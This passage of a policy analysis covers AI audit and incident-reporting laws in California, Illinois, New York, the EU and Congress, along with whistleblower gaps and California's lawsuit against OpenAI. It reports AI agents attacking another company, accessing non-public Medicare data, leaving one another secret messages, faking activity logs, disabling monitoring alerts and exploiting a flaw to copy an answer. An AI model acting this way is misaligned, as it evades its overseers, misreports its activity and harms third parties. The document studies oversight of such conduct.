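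From 1 January 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a covered AI audit in California to be on a public register, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't take on a client if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

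| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Auditors that want the state's designation | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit | Large frontier developers |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | Left to the two parties, within rules on conflicts of interest | The developer |
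| What becomes public? | The state's criteria for auditors | The register and information about each auditor | A redacted audit report |
| When? | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

None of the three laws includes the central reform of the Gujarat experiment. SB 813 comes closest, by forbidding payments that depend on the result of an assessment. That rule prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but it wouldn't change the example of the lenient auditor. That auditor earned $2 million whatever it found, and was tempted to be lenient because it hoped to keep the client next year.

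AB 1405 became weaker in one respect as it went through the legislature. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit. An auditor can therefore apply to the company days after signing a favourable report, and will know this while writing it.

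The register also depends heavily on complaints. The auditor gives its report to the company, which is unlikely to complain about leniency, and the public may never see it. The auditor's own junior staff are best placed to report a bad audit, and the law forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who do. Random re-checks would still be more reliable, because they wouldn't require anyone to risk a career.

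The Illinois law shares a weakness with California's Senate Bill 53: each developer writes the safety framework it has to follow. A vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. The audit is still useful, because an outsider will look for evidence that a company has ignored its own rules. But the public shouldn't take a clean report to mean that the company's models are safe.

### Who backed the laws

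Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. As with Senate Bill 53, their support doesn't make the law a case of regulatory capture. An annual audit costs very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and the threshold spares small competitors, so the law is hard to call a barrier to entry. A more cynical explanation for their support is that a company has little to fear from an audit when it writes the standard and hires the auditor. The companies' reaction to a bill that removed either power would be better evidence of their motives.

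California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views were his own. Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, also made the case for independent verifiers in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. Much of the advocacy for licensed verifiers therefore comes from a small group of people who know each other. This is normal for a new policy idea and no reason to reject it, but legislators who hear the same proposal from several experts shouldn't assume they reached it separately.

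Hadfield and Freedman expect demand for verification to grow even where no law requires it. An insurer could charge verified developers less, and a government could buy only from them. An Ohio bill would give verified developers the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped. These rewards would help by giving developers more reason to pass an audit, but they would not make audits stricter, because developers certified by lenient auditors would receive them too.

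### Are there enough auditors, and what would they check?

Malackowski and Malackowski object that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Carvão and colleagues acknowledged the same problem with their own proposal in 2025, and hoped that market forces would gradually build the profession. The Illinois law at least sets a date by which auditors will be needed.

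The necessary skills are split between different kinds of organisation. Accounting firms know how to test a company's internal controls, document their evidence and stand up to a client's lawyers, but few of their staff could judge whether a test for deceptive behaviour was any good. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research can do that, but they are small, and the embedded evaluations already occupy some of their staff. METR also refuses payment for its assessments, so it would have to change that policy or work unpaid on audits that very rich companies are legally required to commission.

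California's AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules under certain conditions, so legislators evidently expect accountants to take part in AI audits. Joint teams of accountants and AI evaluators would be a sensible way to start. But large accounting firms may have other business with the companies they audit, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

AI auditing lacks standards even more than it lacks staff. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed rules that the company didn't write. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes the beginnings of something similar for AI, with four levels of assurance that range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most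 advanced developers, because nobody yet knows how to do the highest level well.

These levels describe how thorough an audit was, not how safe a model has to be. Even so, they would be easy to add to the Illinois law. If every published report had to state its level, readers could tell a quick document review from a deep investigation, and companies would find it harder to present the first as the second.

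California has started work on the other question. SB 813 requires its agency to draw on existing standards and to hold working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have knowledge that nobody else has, and rivals may catch each other's self-serving suggestions. But they share an interest in standards that all of them can meet. Experience in accounting suggests that industry pressure will be considerable. Hadfield and Clark cite research showing that industry groups supplied 60 to 65 percent of the responses to proposed American accounting standards. California's agency has to report the working groups' findings to the legislature, and it would help if the report showed who had proposed each standard and who had objected.

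Supervising the auditors will also cost money. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's entire budget. The final law lets the state charge auditors a registration fee, which they will presumably pass on to the companies they audit.

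The first auditors will start work before any state has decided who is qualified. Signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire their external auditors by the end of December 2026. The first Illinois audits can begin a year later, when California's criteria for a competent auditor are also due, and California's register opens a year after that. In the first round of audits, an auditor can reliably establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it kept the results and whether anyone acted on them. Illinois could ask auditors to limit their conclusions to questions like these until there are standards for judging the tests themselves.

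## Legal duties, whistleblowers and lawsuits

Illinois audits will be annual, but a government may need to know within days that AI agents have broken into someone's computers. Several laws now require companies to report serious incidents, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Legal pressure like this could undermine partnerships between governments and AI companies, or it could make them credible.

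Legal duties could undermine partnership. Supporters of cooperation argue that companies that fear punishment tend to hand over only the legal minimum and write less down. A badly drafted duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies gain by assessing less if they must report only what their risk assessments find and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be.

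Arnold and Llerena still want stronger duties, because voluntary disclosure exposes companies that come forward to more scrutiny than rivals that keep quiet. A law imposes the same duty on both. Legal compulsion can also cover subjects that a company wouldn't agree to discuss, since a court doesn't have to accept limits the company sets. Mission Local reported that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed its own failures.

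### Three reporting laws

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
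| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires very little detail in incident reports. A report must give the nature and date of the incident and say whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state can share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Large developers must also send the state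 confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way of checking those claims, so the state has to rely on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

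The people working out how to apply the law also move between government and AI companies. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI.

The European Commission has much greater powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, so an outside evaluator could examine a model without the developer's invitation. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so any record of their use is short.

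SB 53 has been in force for longer, but there is little evidence of how it works in practice. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying that its safety report for the model had clarified ambiguous wording in its safety framework. At a state hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

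### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

The first disclosed cyberattack by AI agents acting on their own did not trigger California's reporting duty. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also use. Arnold and Llerena explain that it has four categories, three of which require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury but sets three conditions:

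1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and not their willingness to escape. They were less sure about the first, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The third looked hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and cost little.

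METR later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which considerably strengthens the case on deception. But METR published this in late August, after Snow had spoken. By then the state had already decided that no report was due, without the evidence a report might have contained. Arnold and Llerena criticise the law for this circularity, in which the government needs the information to know whether it is entitled to it.

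The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible. Reason Foundation argues that a narrow law leaves room for experiment and addresses demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. But an attack by about 700 agents on another company was a demonstrated risk. Requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents needn't create much work either. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a short notice immediately and a fuller account later, with periodic reports for lesser events.

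In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted its proposal that developers should have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) describes a change of emphasis, which is more accurate than Engadget's description of a 180-degree turn. The bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was SB 1047, and its 2025 letter to the governor asked for harmonised rules without naming SB 53. The proposal would also need a wider reporting duty, because a company could monitor its models diligently without telling the state what it finds.

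### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was searching for answers during an evaluation accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The public learned of the breach later that month from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

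On 29 September, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly apologised. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said that the breach was accidental and "not super sophisticated", and that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI said that the model had seen no personal health records. The government may have caused some of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that e-mails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

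Suppose each of the laws had applied, and that OpenAI had sent its report on the day it e-mailed Australia:

| Law | Was the breach reportable? | Would 10 September have been in time? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the published facts don't suggest deception | Only if OpenAI discovered the breach on or after 26 August |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | No, because even a discovery on 31 August would have required a report by 3 September |
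| EU AI Act | Doubtful, because the model was unreleased and the harm was slight | Not under the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, the closest fit |
| FRONTIER Act (a pending federal bill) | It would depend on whether this counted as a "serious" safety incident | It would depend on the final deadline |

Australia would have been in much the same position even if the breach had been reportable. Companies report to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and none of the three laws requires a company to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. California's list of bodies it can share reports with doesn't include foreign governments. The EU can share confidential information with other countries only if they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

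Data-breach laws generally put the duty to notify on the organisation whose data was taken, because legislators don't expect intruders to report themselves. When the intruder is an AI agent, a law-abiding company is responsible for it and may be the only party that knows about the intrusion. The law should therefore require the developer to tell the victim promptly, through a contact point that someone monitors.

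Even a good notification law would have removed at most half of the twelve-week delay between the breach and the e-mail, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach for at least the first six weeks. A deadline that starts at discovery rewards a company for discovering problems late, so OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models during training and testing would be a useful addition.

### The FRONTIER Act

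H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, is the federal bill that could replace the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size.

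Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies would gain a single set of rules, and the public would gain independent audits in every state but might lose New York's 72-hour deadline, depending on the final text. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a review of that framework, makes the usual case for a federal law that overrides state laws.

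In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and a December vote in the House would leave the Senate only a few weeks.

### Who can speak up, and to whom

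Because SB 53 gives the state no regular way to check companies' reports, it relies heavily on employees who know that a report is false or missing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the law as banning retaliation against employees or contractors who report catastrophic risks. But the statute's definition covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it protects a safety researcher but probably not a cloud engineer who notices an agent outside its test environment.

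A protected employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a superior. That law helps less when the danger comes from legal activity, and much of frontier development is legal.

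SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. An engineer who told METR or Apollo Research about a skipped test would therefore probably have no protection under it, although a court might take a wider view if the employer had told staff to cooperate with the evaluator. Anthropic lets its employees speak to METR much as they would to a colleague, but an employer can withdraw such permission, and it doesn't give a dismissed employee a right to sue. The gap matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety employees. California could close it by adding to the list evaluators that the company has given access or the state has designated. These evaluators already handle confidential material, so the change would add little risk of leaks.

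European law is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They can go to the authorities first and, in some circumstances, to the public, such as when the authorities have failed to act. The directive doesn't clearly make a private evaluator an official recipient of reports either.

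These laws do little to protect campaigners who talk to insiders. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that helped draft SB 53, said that a sheriff acting for OpenAI had served him with a subpoena at home. It demanded his communications about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation. Kwon replied that the subpoena was part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly wrote that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to ask who funded its critics, but demanding messages from former employees could deter people from speaking to any outside group.

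### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month and sued the company on 16 November. His two claims rest on older and more general laws than SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or disturbs a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that no court had ruled on either claim.

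| California's allegation | OpenAI's answer | What other evidence there is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests models | It has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards | A matter for the court |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times | Every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and no other incident was as severe as the Hugging Face attack | The number is OpenAI's own, given to the state; it doesn't mean 80 cyberattacks |
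| The attack was foreseeable | The lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out | OpenAI's own investigation found warning signs |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry | It briefed the attorney general's office several times and did not stonewall | Disputed |

The allegation that the attack was foreseeable has some support from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, in one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. Some earned rewards for it, and one exploited a flaw to copy the answer it was supposed to work out. OpenAI said such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. It could have known this without knowing that agents would attack another company, and a court will have to decide how much it should have inferred.

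The fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so each would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. Counting every misled customer would produce a far larger sum. The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

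The suit may also produce evidence through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that this could generate a fuller account of what happened. It could cover the questions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. Myrow cautioned that a settlement before trial could keep much of this evidence from the public.

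OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents and California hasn't sued them over those. But the Hugging Face attack was the largest known case, and a state can reasonably start with it. The complaint would be stronger if California ignored an equally serious attack by another company's agents.

### The Federal Trade Commission and other states

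A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Myrow describes the inquiry as following the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, and it can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but opening an inquiry does not mean it has accused any company of wrongdoing. Myrow noted that these investigations can take years.

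Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and 15 other states have told the company to preserve its records. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users rather than how the company contains its agents.

### Did companies disclose more or less?

Legal pressure didn't end OpenAI's voluntary cooperation, and the company published a good deal while it was under investigation. Its technical report on the Hugging Face attack appeared in the same week as Alabama's subpoena. In September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. After California's subpoena, it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring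 alerts and disable monitoring. On 16 November, the day California sued, it announced its four agreements with embedded assessors.

OpenAI seems to have been less forthcoming when answering the state's own questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI was more open about subjects it chose than about those the state chose. That fits the fear that companies hand over the minimum when compelled, but it also shows why a government would want the power to choose the subject.

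The suit gives companies the same reason for caution as the consumers' antitrust suit did. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report about disabled monitoring and the company's research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

This evidence doesn't show whether legal compulsion makes companies more forthcoming. OpenAI was also under pressure from the press, its customers and its own staff, and it might have published the same reports without any subpoenas. Only 18 days passed between California's suit and 4 December, too short a time for any chilling effect to appear. A better test will be whether OpenAI still publishes unflattering research in 2027, and whether it starts disclosing less than rivals that California hasn't sued.

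Legislators can reduce the risk before the result is known. American pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent mistakes to a confidential federal programme can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI reporting law could similarly bar the state from using a prompt and honest report as evidence for a fine, but let it investigate the same incident by other means. A company that hid an incident would not be protected.
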